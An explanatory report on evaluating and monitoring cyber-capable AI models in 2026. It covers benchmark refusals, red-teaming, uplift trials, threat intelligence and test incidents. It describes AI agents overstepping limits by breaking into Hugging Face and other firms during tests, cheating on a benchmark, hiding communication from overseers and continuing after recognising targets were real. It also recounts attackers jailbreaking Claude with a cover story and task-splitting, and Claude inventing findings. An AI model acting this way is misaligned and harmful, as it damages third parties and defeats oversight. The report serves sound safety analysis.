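The score Microsoft publicised most was its MDASH system's result on CyberGym, a set of more than 1,500 tasks that involve analysing real vulnerabilities in 188 software projects. MDASH's score rose from 88.4% to 95.95% when Microsoft replaced 80% of its models with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash. On 1,500 tasks, that would cut failures from about 174 to 61. Suleyman and Gallot (2026) report in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* that the new score is 12 points above that of Anthropic's Mythos.

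The score is for the whole system, not the new model alone. According to Suleyman and Gallot, the new model can handle up to 90% of the work, and MDASH sends the hardest 10% to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The Decoder's *Microsoft launches its own cybersecurity model MAI-Cyber-1-Flash but still depends on OpenAI* notes this dependence. CircleID's *Microsoft Launches AI Cybersecurity Model to Boost MDASH Performance and Cut Costs* reports that Microsoft had not fully disclosed its evaluation criteria and that the score was not yet on CyberGym's public leaderboard.

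The new model probably accounts for much of the gain, because Microsoft's best earlier version of MDASH also used GPT-5.4. But a criminal who stole MAI-Cyber-1-Flash would not get GPT-5.4 or MDASH with it, and the model scored much lower when Microsoft ran it alone with a simple command-line tool.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score for the model alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CRSBench | The full process of finding and fixing flaws automatically | 0.651 |
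| CyberSecEval 4, threat intelligence | Understanding reports about attackers | 0.553 |
| CyberSecEval 4, malware analysis | Working out what malicious software does | 0.33 |
| CVEBench | Exploiting real flaws in web applications | 0.314 |
| ExploitGym, userspace | Writing exploits for ordinary programs | 0 |
| ExploitGym, kernel | Writing exploits for the core of an operating system | 0 |
| ExploitGym, browser | Writing exploits for web browsers | 0 |

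The last two rows are the closest to the attacks that OpenAI's experts had Astra carry out. They seem reassuring at first, since a model that can't write a single working browser exploit is far from having dangerous hacking skills.

### Why a zero may show refusal

Microsoft ran these benchmarks on the version it released, which it had trained not to carry out offensive tasks. ExploitGym's tasks require writing exploits, so a model that can write one but declines scores zero, the same as a model that can't.

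Refusals can hide a lot of ability. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of a benchmark's 100 tasks but refuses 95 of them. It would solve about ten if it attempted them all, but it has a 59% chance (0.9^5) of solving none of the five it attempts.

Astra's standard safeguards stopped nearly all the exploit requests that the model completed for vetted users. When OpenAI released a specialised model in November, it claimed that the new model outperformed Astra on most cyber tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request" (The Vanguard USA, *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, 2026). To make this comparison, OpenAI evidently had to separate Astra's refusals from its failures.

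Test scores also depend on how testers count refusals. OpenAI counted them as correct answers in one of Astra's biology tests. If Microsoft had done the same with ExploitGym, a model that refused every task would have scored 100% instead of zero. Neither score would measure the model's ability, but someone would have had to investigate a score of 100%.

MAI-Cyber-1-Flash probably lacked the ability, at least for kernels and browsers, rather than refusing because of its safety training, though Microsoft's published scores can't confirm this. CVEBench also requires attacks, and the model scored 0.314 there, so its safety training didn't make it refuse all offensive tasks. Browsers and operating systems are usually much harder to attack than web applications. Even Astra, a far larger model, needed more than a day for its first browser attack. A small model with a simple tool would probably fail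 at that even without safety training.

Microsoft staff could check by reading the ExploitGym transcripts and counting the refusals. They could run the benchmark on a copy saved before the safety training, if the company kept one, or retrain a copy to stop refusing, as someone who stole the weights might. Retraining would also test whether the model had forgotten the material on weapons. Microsoft may already know the answer and not have published it, because the AI Red Team's benchmarks included developing complete exploits and the experts tried to elicit the model's abilities.

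Product red-teamers have little reason to ask this question in their usual work, because they want to know whether a product will do something harmful, and a refusal is a good result. But a refusal prevents testers from measuring what a model is capable of. Amazon's testers faced the same problem when Nova Premier's content filters interrupted its cyber challenges.

The release version is the one customers will use, and it's safer to test. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models that broke into Hugging Face were operating with reduced safeguards "to allow for full testing of cyber risks". A company that wants to know a cyber model's full ability therefore needs to contain the model as well as elicit that ability. Microsoft's isolated test network would have been a sensible place to do both.

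### MAI Cyber 2 Flash and its lead over Astra

Microsoft announced a stronger model, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, on 17 November 2026. Microsoft's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) claims that the model beats GPT-6 Astra on CyberGym-E2E, a benchmark of finding real vulnerabilities, at less than 2% of the cost per task. OpenAI rates Astra Critical for cybersecurity.

The lead is small, 92.3% to 91.5% according to IT之家's *微软最具性价比网安 AI 模型 MAI Cyber 2 Flash 登场*, a Chinese news report. Microsoft calculated the scores on 813 tasks after dropping 92 that overlapped with the sources of its training data. Dropping them was good practice, but the difference is about seven tasks, and chance alone could move either score by about a percentage point.

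It is also unclear which version of Astra Microsoft used. TrustList's *MAI Cyber 2 Flash* (2026), which draws on Microsoft's footnotes, describes a result "against 91.5% for a larger rival model using half the reasoning budget". Either model could be the one with half the budget. Astra might outscore Microsoft's model at an equal budget if Astra had the smaller one, but if Microsoft's model did, its result is more impressive than it looks.

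It is also unclear whether Astra ran with its standard safeguards or with the looser ones that OpenAI gives to vetted defenders. Refusals can't have affected the result much, because Astra failed only 8.5% of the tasks, or about 69. But the lead would disappear if Astra refused just seven tasks that it could have solved.

The claim about cost is better supported. TrustList gives Microsoft's list price as $0.10 per million input tokens, compared with $10 for Astra, and output prices also differ by a factor of 100. Microsoft's model could use almost twice as many tokens as Astra and still cost less than 2% as much, so a user could make about 50 attempts for the price of one with Astra. That would help a defender with a lot of code to check, and it would help an attacker just as much if one got hold of the model.

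Microsoft also compared MAI Cyber 2 Flash with GPT-5.6 Cyber, an OpenAI model specialised for security, on WebExploitBench. With equal reasoning budgets, the Microsoft model scored 40.4% and the OpenAI model 38.4%. This result may be a better indicator of how dangerous the model is than the comparison with Astra, since an attacker has to exploit a flaw as well as find it.

None of this shows that MAI Cyber 2 Flash belongs at a Critical level. OpenAI's case for Astra's rating included working attacks on a browser and an operating system, and a high score for finding flaws is weaker evidence. But while the first model might have been excused from a rating because it was too small to matter, that argument is hard to make for a model that Microsoft advertises as better than Astra. Microsoft does not appear to have published a model card for the new model, so it is unclear whether it has a rating.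 The model replaces its predecessor for eligible customers from mid-December, and a card could still come before then.

Microsoft limits access to the new model, as it did with the first. The Korea Times' *Microsoft unveils AI models for coding, cybersecurity as it takes on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company will offer it to a limited group of customers, and that Suleyman called preventing harmful actions and ensuring that AI behaves as intended his top priority. Controlling access may well be the most effective protection for a model that customers can reach only through Microsoft's own security products. The company still needs to know what the model could do without that protection, because that determines how well it must guard the weights.

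### What carries over from attacking products

The AI Red Team's experience is directly useful for safeguards evaluation. The four firms OpenAI hired to look for jailbreaks in Astra did the kind of work that Microsoft's team does on ordinary products. The team's tool PyRIT can also run the same attacks against a chatbot's rules on hate speech or a model's refusal to write malware, as long as someone competent judges the answers.

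The habit of thinking like an attacker does too. A benchmark scores each task separately, whereas the experts who tested MAI-Cyber-1-Flash looked for ways to combine its outputs. Red-teamers also examine the whole system around a model, including entry points such as the hiring assistant's application form.

Elicitation methods from product red-teaming only partly carry over to catastrophic-risk assessment. A jailbreak can get past a refusal, but it doesn't by itself show the most a model can do. A product red-teamer can stop once an attack works, because the developers then have something to fix, while a catastrophic-risk assessor has to keep going to find out how much worse the outcome could be.

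Microsoft's team grew out of security testing, so it is far better placed to judge an exploit than a laboratory protocol. Even in cybersecurity, a count of harmful answers is a poor guide to danger. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports tests of 1,849 misuse prompts for Scale AI, which offers such testing. The leading open-weight model broke the rules 44% of the time, while the two best closed models did so less than 1% of the time.

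Those rates measure how willing the models are to help. A model that breaks the rules 44% of the time by writing attack code that doesn't run could do less harm than one that breaks them once with code that takes down a hospital. Oathout and colleagues therefore recommend testing a model as an agent that writes and runs code, and having cyber experts judge whether the result is dangerous. They also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. Microsoft's first cyber model probably fails this way fairly often, because the company deliberately made it cautious about ambiguous requests.

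### What only a controlled trial can measure

Even an expert who reads every answer can't measure uplift without a comparison group. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) used one in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks that together model the process of making a virus.

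The AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers had access to versions without safety classifiers, which block dangerous answers, so blocking was less likely to distort the result. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group.

Four novices succeeded with the models' help, but about as many would probably have succeeded without it, judging by the internet group. If there had been no comparison group, the four successes would have looked alarming. A product red-teamer reading the AI group's conversations might have expected the models to make more difference, because they gave usable step-by-step instructions for some tasks and similar models outperform experts on biology benchmarks.

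The conversations and surveys suggest why the models helped so little. For one of the core tasks, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, and the AI group found the models less helpful as the study went on. Much of the difficulty lay in handling equipment and materials, which a written benchmark doesn't test. Benchmark scores overstated how useful these models were to novices. Tests can also understate a model's danger when the model refuses to answer.

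The trial leaves open the possibility that AI helped. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. From the pooled data, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. The models date from mid-2025, so the trial is weak evidence about the far more capable models of late 2026.

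Even this trial, the largest of its kind with public results, was too small to settle the question. It took 39 four-hour sessions, and only nine people finished the core tasks. A cyber version would be cheaper because it needs no laboratory, but it would still need many participants. Suppose 30% of moderately skilled people can break into a test network with public tools, and 40% can with the model. By the usual statistical formula, researchers would need about 350 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A company would struggle to organise this before every release, so it makes sense to use benchmarks and expert testing first and save trials for models that come close to a threshold.

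Assessors then have to decide what the result means. In the internet group, 6.6% finished, and the range that Hong and colleagues found would put the AI group's true success rate between about 5% and 16%. An assessor applying Microsoft's High level might reasonably call a rise from 6.6% to 16% meaningful help and a rise to 8.7%, the central estimate, too small to matter. The data allow both readings, but assessors have to choose one before release. Product red-teamers get little practice at that kind of decision, because they report flaws and leave developers to fix them.

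## Threat intelligence teams and the espionage campaign of 2025

Threat intelligence teams look for what attackers are already doing with AI models, while benchmarks, red-teaming and controlled trials help predict what attackers could do. These teams amount to a third safety function alongside responsible-AI review and catastrophic-risk assessment, and they do most of their work after a model is released.

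Security companies tracked hacking groups long before generative AI, mainly by studying break-ins at their customers. A company that runs a model can also see what an attacker asked the model to do. Anthropic's team has used this evidence to study much more than hacking, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities). Some of these would concern a responsible-AI reviewer and others a catastrophic-risk assessor.

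### From a signal to a ban

An investigation starts with a signal, often from a classifier that scans conversations for signs of misuse. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic had found them through automated safeguards and its investigators' own work.

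Investigators then link accounts, because banning one does little if the attacker has others. One Iranian actor used free accounts in 16 organisations, each with a single user. Linking is harder when the attacker uses someone else's account. In one case, criminals stole a company's AI key, which lets software send requests to a model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In the AI provider's records, those requests would have appeared to come from a legitimate customer.

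The next step is attribution, or working out who is behind the accounts. Investigators compare language, targets and working methods with what others have published about known groups. Anthropic used such comparisons to connect one actor to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. Skill used to be a helpful clue because only a well-funded team could run a complicated operation, but Anthropic says AI has made this clue unreliable. Anthropic never identified who used Claude to draft plans for a Chinese anti-torpedo weapon, but it could still ban the account.

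After the bans, the team warns victims where it can and shares its findings with governments. If the attackers also used another company's models, it tells that company. It also passes what it learned to the staff who build classifiers and other safeguards.

### How Anthropic found GTG-1002

Anthropic detected its best-known case in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it that November. It labelled the attackers GTG-1002 and judged them to be a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

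The attackers built a system that ran several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with security-testing tools that were mostly free to download. They told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. They also broke the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude searched for weaknesses, got into some systems, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value.

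The cover story worked long enough for the group to launch its campaign, but the sustained activity eventually exposed the attackers. At its peak, the system sent thousands of requests, several per second, faster than any person could type.

Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins, or roughly one target in six or seven if that means four or five. The bans could not remove the group from networks it had already entered, and Anthropic saw evidence that the group had handed its access to other teams for longer operations.

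### How much of the work the model did

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided what data to take.

In one example from the 2025 account, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. The human share of the time in both was between about 1% and 14%. But time is a poor measure of importance, since a person may take only two minutes to decide whether an attack goes ahead.

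Claude's mistakes also slowed the attackers. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work or by presenting public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check every result, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### How strong the evidence is

Outsiders can check little of the 2025 account of GTG-1002, because it names no victims and gives no technical indicators, such as internet addresses or file fingerprints, that other investigators could look for in their own records. Anthropic did publish indicators for some cases in its next threat report, in September 2026. Even then, The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that the company makes claims that "cannot be verified" and that the media repeats them uncritically. The user identified no particular error,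 but the complaint fits the 2025 account better than the one that prompted it.

The figure of 80 to 90% is the weakest of the main claims. Anthropic inferred it from the speed, volume and pattern of requests to Claude, and acknowledges that it can see only how Claude was used. If the attackers also spent weeks planning, used other models or worked by hand on the networks they entered, none of that would appear in its records. Humans could therefore have done a much larger share of the campaign's work than the figure implies.

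Anthropic also called this the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale", although people approved each major step. Guru and colleagues later gave the group the maximum risk score of 100, compared with an average of 46.8 for the 832 accounts. Anthropic designed the scoring system, so the score is not independent confirmation.

One reason to believe the broader account is that Anthropic admitted that a simple cover story had fooled its model and that the model had made things up. A company inventing a flattering story would probably leave those details out. But the case was also good publicity for Claude's capabilities, and Anthropic used it to argue that defenders should adopt AI.

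Google has since found similar attacks from the victims' side. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), Google's investigators examined a criminal operation in which AI agents planned, built and ran a mass theft of passwords in under six hours. But in September 2026, a year after GTG-1002, Google had still not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. Claude probably did most of the routine work for GTG-1002, but the evidence that the attack mostly ran itself is weaker.

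### From the 2024 disclosure to the reports of 2026

Companies had been publishing such cases for less than two years when Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002. On 14 February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI released a joint investigation of state-backed hackers who had used OpenAI's models. OpenAI closed the hackers' accounts. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) focused on groups the company already knew.

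Microsoft and OpenAI had identified no significant attacks, according to Campus Technology's *Microsoft, OpenAI Shut Down State-Sponsored Hackers Using OpenAI LLMs* (2024). One Chinese group, Salmon Typhoon, seemed to be testing whether a chatbot was useful for researching sensitive topics and prominent people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) concluded that the company's models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking.

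By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Seven of the eight cases in its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) involve deceiving people: three are scams and four are covert influence operations. OpenAI's threat intelligence team therefore covers persuasion, which the company's catastrophic-risk assessors no longer track.

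Google publishes most often. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on activity in Gemini, Google's model, and on break-ins investigated by Mandiant, its incident-response business. The November edition described a sharp change since September. According to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, Google had found a system, used against websites in France, that analysed and exploited flaws with no person involved. Attackers still mostly target known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and on a larger scale.

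Amazon is the hardest of the five companies to assess. It does not appear to regularly publish reports on how people misuse its Nova models, and its Bedrock service does not store or review customers' prompts.

| Company | Evidence its investigators can use | Publications in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Activity on Claude | Analysis of 832 banned accounts (June), cases from seven areas of harm (September) |
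| OpenAI | Activity on its own models | Eight cases, mostly scams and influence operations (February) |
| Google | Activity on Gemini, and break-ins that Mandiant investigates | Four editions of its tracker (February, May, September, November) |
| Microsoft | Its own services, and attacks that its security business tracks | Research on how attackers use AI (March), a method of stealing data from travellers (July) |
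| Amazon | Its own cloud, but not stored Bedrock prompts | Apparently no regular report on misuse of Nova |

### What an older security business adds

Google's and Microsoft's security businesses give them an advantage in finding cyberattacks. A victim may call in Google's Mandiant whatever AI model the attacker used, if any. Anthropic sees an attack only if some of it passes through Claude.

The difference matters most for models that attackers run themselves. According to ynet's *גוגל*, an Israeli news report on Google's September findings, a Chinese espionage group broke into organisations' cloud accounts and installed open-source models there, so the victims paid for the computing power and the group avoided the monitoring that comes with commercial AI services. No model developer would have seen the group's prompts. Google was able to report the activity probably because it also studies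 break-ins.

A case from 2026 shows how the two kinds of evidence fit together. In July, Microsoft described a method of delivering malware and stealing data through hotel Wi-Fi. Two months later, Anthropic described the same method in its case study of the suspected Midnight Blizzard group, and also reported how the attackers had prepared their malware. They had AI agents test it against security products and rebuild it until it went undetected.

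A security business helps much less when there is no break-in to investigate. Anthropic found a group in Russia writing software for a swarm of attack drones, and a consultant building Mali's intelligence service a surveillance system that covered about 25 million SIM cards. Governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have traditionally uncovered weapons programmes, often from recovered hardware. An AI company may now notice one while the engineers are still writing the code.

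The established technology companies lead in reporting on cyberattacks, largely because they were already doing that work, but the AI laboratories have published more about other kinds of misuse. Amazon has published little, which suggests that being large and established isn't enough to make a company a leader in this area.

### How findings reach pre-release testing

Most findings lead to better safeguards. After GTG-1002, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began building systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Google uses its findings to improve both Gemini's classifiers and the model.

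The analysis of the 832 accounts suggested what those classifiers should look for. Guru and colleagues found that 69% of the attackers used Claude to develop tools such as malware, but the 6.5% who used it to move through a network they had already entered had much higher average risk scores. The number of techniques an attacker used was a poor indicator of risk. GTG-1002 used 30, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers, and stood out because its system connected them into one operation. Anthropic is therefore developing ways to detect long sequences of autonomous actions.

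A new capability test changes what assessors know about a model before release, whereas a better classifier changes what its safeguards catch. The clearest example for capability testing comes from Anthropic's cases on conventional weapons, in which one group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all, and the group test-fired a rocket. The launch apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why.

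Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies what its models can do, also built new evaluations that test whether a model can work out where people are from fragments of information, and whether it can help engineer weapons such as a drone that hits a moving target. Successive models have improved steadily on both. Anthropic says the evaluations were developed "in tandem" with its report on these cases, so it isn't certain that the cases prompted them. It doesn't say whether a high score could delay a release.

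OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon don't track conventional weapons in their frontier frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that no company commits to a process for discovering new kinds of danger. A threat intelligence team routinely does some of this discovery, because attackers don't limit themselves to the categories in a framework.

Threat intelligence is less useful for measuring uplift. In its 2026 cases, Anthropic tries to judge how much AI added to an attacker's speed, scale and depth, but it can't observe the same attacker working without AI. It has no comparison group like the internet-only group in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial.

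### What the investigators miss

Threat intelligence can limit harm, but companies usually ban attackers only after someone has been harmed. Sometimes a ban comes too late to stop the project. The Malian system was already running on local models when Anthropic banned its builder, so it kept working. The group in Yemen had already built a simulation toolkit that didn't need Claude.

Catching misuse after the harm has begun is tolerable for fraud, where stopping a gang after ten victims may save the next thousand, but it is a bad way to deal with a pathogen. GTG-1002 was also unusually easy to notice because it sent several requests a second at its peak, whereas someone planning a biological attack might ask fifty careful questions over six months.

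Users planning an attack are hard to find, even with an excellent classifier, because they are so rare. Suppose ten of a company's 100 million users are planning an attack. Its classifier catches all ten and wrongly flags only one innocent user in a thousand. Investigators would have to sort through about 100,000 false alarms to find the ten real cases.

A lack of known misuse is weak evidence of safety. Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos families, apart from one case of distillation. The models' safeguards may have worked, attackers may have got what they needed from weaker models, or some misuse may have gone unnoticed. Guru and colleagues report that the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of their study, and they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

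Attackers also spread their work across different companies' AI tools. OpenAI found a suspected Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts for another company's video generator. OpenAI could see the prompts but presumably not the videos, while the other company would have seen the videos but not the ChatGPT conversations. Sharing information between companies helps only after one of them has noticed something suspicious.

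A company cannot monitor how people use a model they download and run themselves, such as Amazon's Ergo. It has to find the dangers before it releases the weights, because it will have no logs to search afterwards.

### Reading users' conversations

Investigators can do little of this without reading what customers write. Anthropic knows, for example, that the group in Yemen had one copy of Claude write code and another review it, which the company could hardly have learned without access to records of the sessions.

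Investigations also cover innocent material. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the Russian drone developers and found that they had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. A person or program presumably had to examine that work to find this out.

Privacy rules and contracts limit the data a company can collect and keep. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. Preventing fraud and protecting security can justify processing personal data, but the company has to show that the processing is necessary. Contracts can be stricter because many business customers don't want a supplier keeping their documents.

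A company can avoid storing much by checking each request as it arrives. Anthropic now does this on its most capable models, blocking requests such as those for ransomware. But GTG-1002 and others got around such checks by splitting their work into harmless-looking pieces. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from the Iranian actor with accounts in 16 organisations, but was less consistent when the actor spread the work over smaller sessions. To recognise the pattern, a company has to keep the earlier sessions and connect them. If an attacker spreads a project over 90 days and the company deletes conversations after 30, investigators can never see more than a third of the project at once.

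Keeping only flagged conversations for longer is a sensible compromise, although it fails if no part of an attack triggers a flag. Automated analysis can also reduce how many conversations people read. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyze the data on GTG-1002. Having software read private messages is still an intrusion, though probably a smaller one than having a stranger read them.

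The prompts from the software firm's hiring assistant contain the CVs of applicants who have never had an account with the laboratory. A responsible-AI reviewer would want those CVs deleted as soon as the firm had finished with them, while an investigator looking for hidden requests about weapons would want to keep them for months. The firm can't fully satisfy both. If it bought the model through a cloud company, the laboratory may not have the prompts at all.

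## AI agents that entered outside systems during testing in 2026

Threat intelligence teams look for attackers among a company's customers, but in July 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. Over the next two months Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had also entered real organisations' systems during tests.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

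OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, an exploit-writing benchmark. To measure the most they could do, it left off the cyber safeguards that protect its public products. It meant for the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but an internal research model of similar size was responsible for most of the activity. OpenAI had trained that model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release it.

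METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on outside systems. From 11 to 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained a limited amount of internal data. They also broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud service.

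The agents were trying to pass the test, ExploitGym. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and some tasks were impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The agents had found a way to get correct answers by cheating, but they expected the scoring program to check how they got the answers. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI gives more weight to their search for ready-made solutions. The attack gained the agents nothing, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they got their answers.

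Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but most joined it anyway, including over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the shared message board for at least four hours beforehand. Some agents refused. One hesitated because it thought the attack was unauthorised, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A model that behaves well when tested alone could therefore still behave badly in a group.

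### The warnings OpenAI missed

Agents had been leaving messages for one another in OpenAI's training runs since May. In late May, an internal team noticed some of the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity that triggered it to an ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

On 4 July the agents' activity disabled the internal service they were using to communicate. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them should have led to an earlier response.

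Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents only on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, and disclosed this on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

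An alert on 19 July about agents attacking OpenAI's own research systems led the company to the connection. In one of that day's test runs, agents running on another unreleased model regained administrator access to an internal service. That model was from the same family as Astra but had different later training.

METR's account is the best outside check on OpenAI's own, but OpenAI set many of the terms of the review. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates they examined and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions.

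The researchers left most of the analysis of more than a thousand very long transcripts to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The message count is probably sound because it comes from a copy of the message board, but the finding about motive depends more on interpretation. The investigation did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how the behaviour arose in training.

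### Three more companies and one testing firm

Anthropic began checking its own cyber tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all of them that day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had entered the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. All six involved a test environment run by Irregular, the security company that also tested Astra for OpenAI. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

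In early August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside service. Meta blamed a mistake by its testing partner, according to Moon (2026) in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, reported that a testing partner's misconfiguration was the cause.

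| Company | Disclosed | Outside systems that its models entered | Who ran the test environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 21 July | Hugging Face, and an application on Modal | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | 30 July | Three organisations | Irregular |
| Meta | Early August | One outside service | Irregular |
| Google | September | Three companies | Irregular |

OpenAI also had incidents in Irregular's environment, separate from the Hugging Face break-in. Irregular says that the cases at all four developers were one issue and that it notified them in late July. Google publicly confirmed its case about seven weeks later.

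The four affected developers were two laboratories and two incumbents, Google and Meta. Frontier frameworks often treat outside testers as a check on the developer, but these four developers depended on the same tester, and one mistake affected them all.

### A fault in the test or in the model

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that Irregular's statement changes the meaning of these incidents. A model that is told it is in an exercise and told to attack is doing what it was asked. Four companies separately losing control of their models would be evidence of what AI can do, whereas one badly configured test is a problem of managing a supplier.

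This explains how the models reached the internet. It doesn't fully explain what they did there, because Anthropic's three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** took login details from a company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four of its runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it never stopped for that reason.
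- **Claude Mythos 5** published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. It had reasoned early on that this would be wrong on the real internet. It then concluded that the setting was fake, partly because the computers gave the date as 2026.
- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

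Gemini also stopped in all three of its cases, according to a statement from Google's Heather Adkins quoted in TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. The newest of Anthropic's three models behaved best, which might mean that better models are safer in this respect, but Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases.

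In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By 31 August it was also blaming two alignment problems, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. The August explanation fits Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 better, because a human tester who suspected that a target was real would be expected to stop and ask.

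The Hugging Face break-in is harder to blame on a configuration mistake. OpenAI's agents had to defeat controls meant to keep them off the internet, and then attacked a company no one had told them to attack.

### Which checks could have caught it

A responsible-AI review like Microsoft's would probably not have looked at these tests, because OpenAI's research model had no declared use to examine. A break-in at a software company also doesn't fit any of Microsoft's sensitive-use criteria well. But Microsoft's newer rules for agents cover what an agent can reach and which permissions it has. Checking those things in a test environment might have revealed the open internet connection at Irregular.

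Catastrophic-risk assessors were already involved, since they use tests like ExploitGym to measure cyber ability. OpenAI's framework ties safeguards to a model's capability level, which staff need test results to determine. The research model did its damage before this testing was finished. A company can avoid this by assuming the worst about a model before testing it, much as OpenAI did with Astra in August.

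ExploitGym was also a poor measure of the danger because it scores each agent's work on its own task. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Capability thresholds don't measure whether a model will stay within its instructions. Microsoft does track loss of control, but it has not set risk levels for it.

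An alignment assessment had the best chance of detecting the problem. In a later review, OpenAI found that serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the training runs behind the research model, which an assessment could have detected. OpenAI has since promised to run alignment evaluations on models it uses only internally, which suggests it had not done so consistently.

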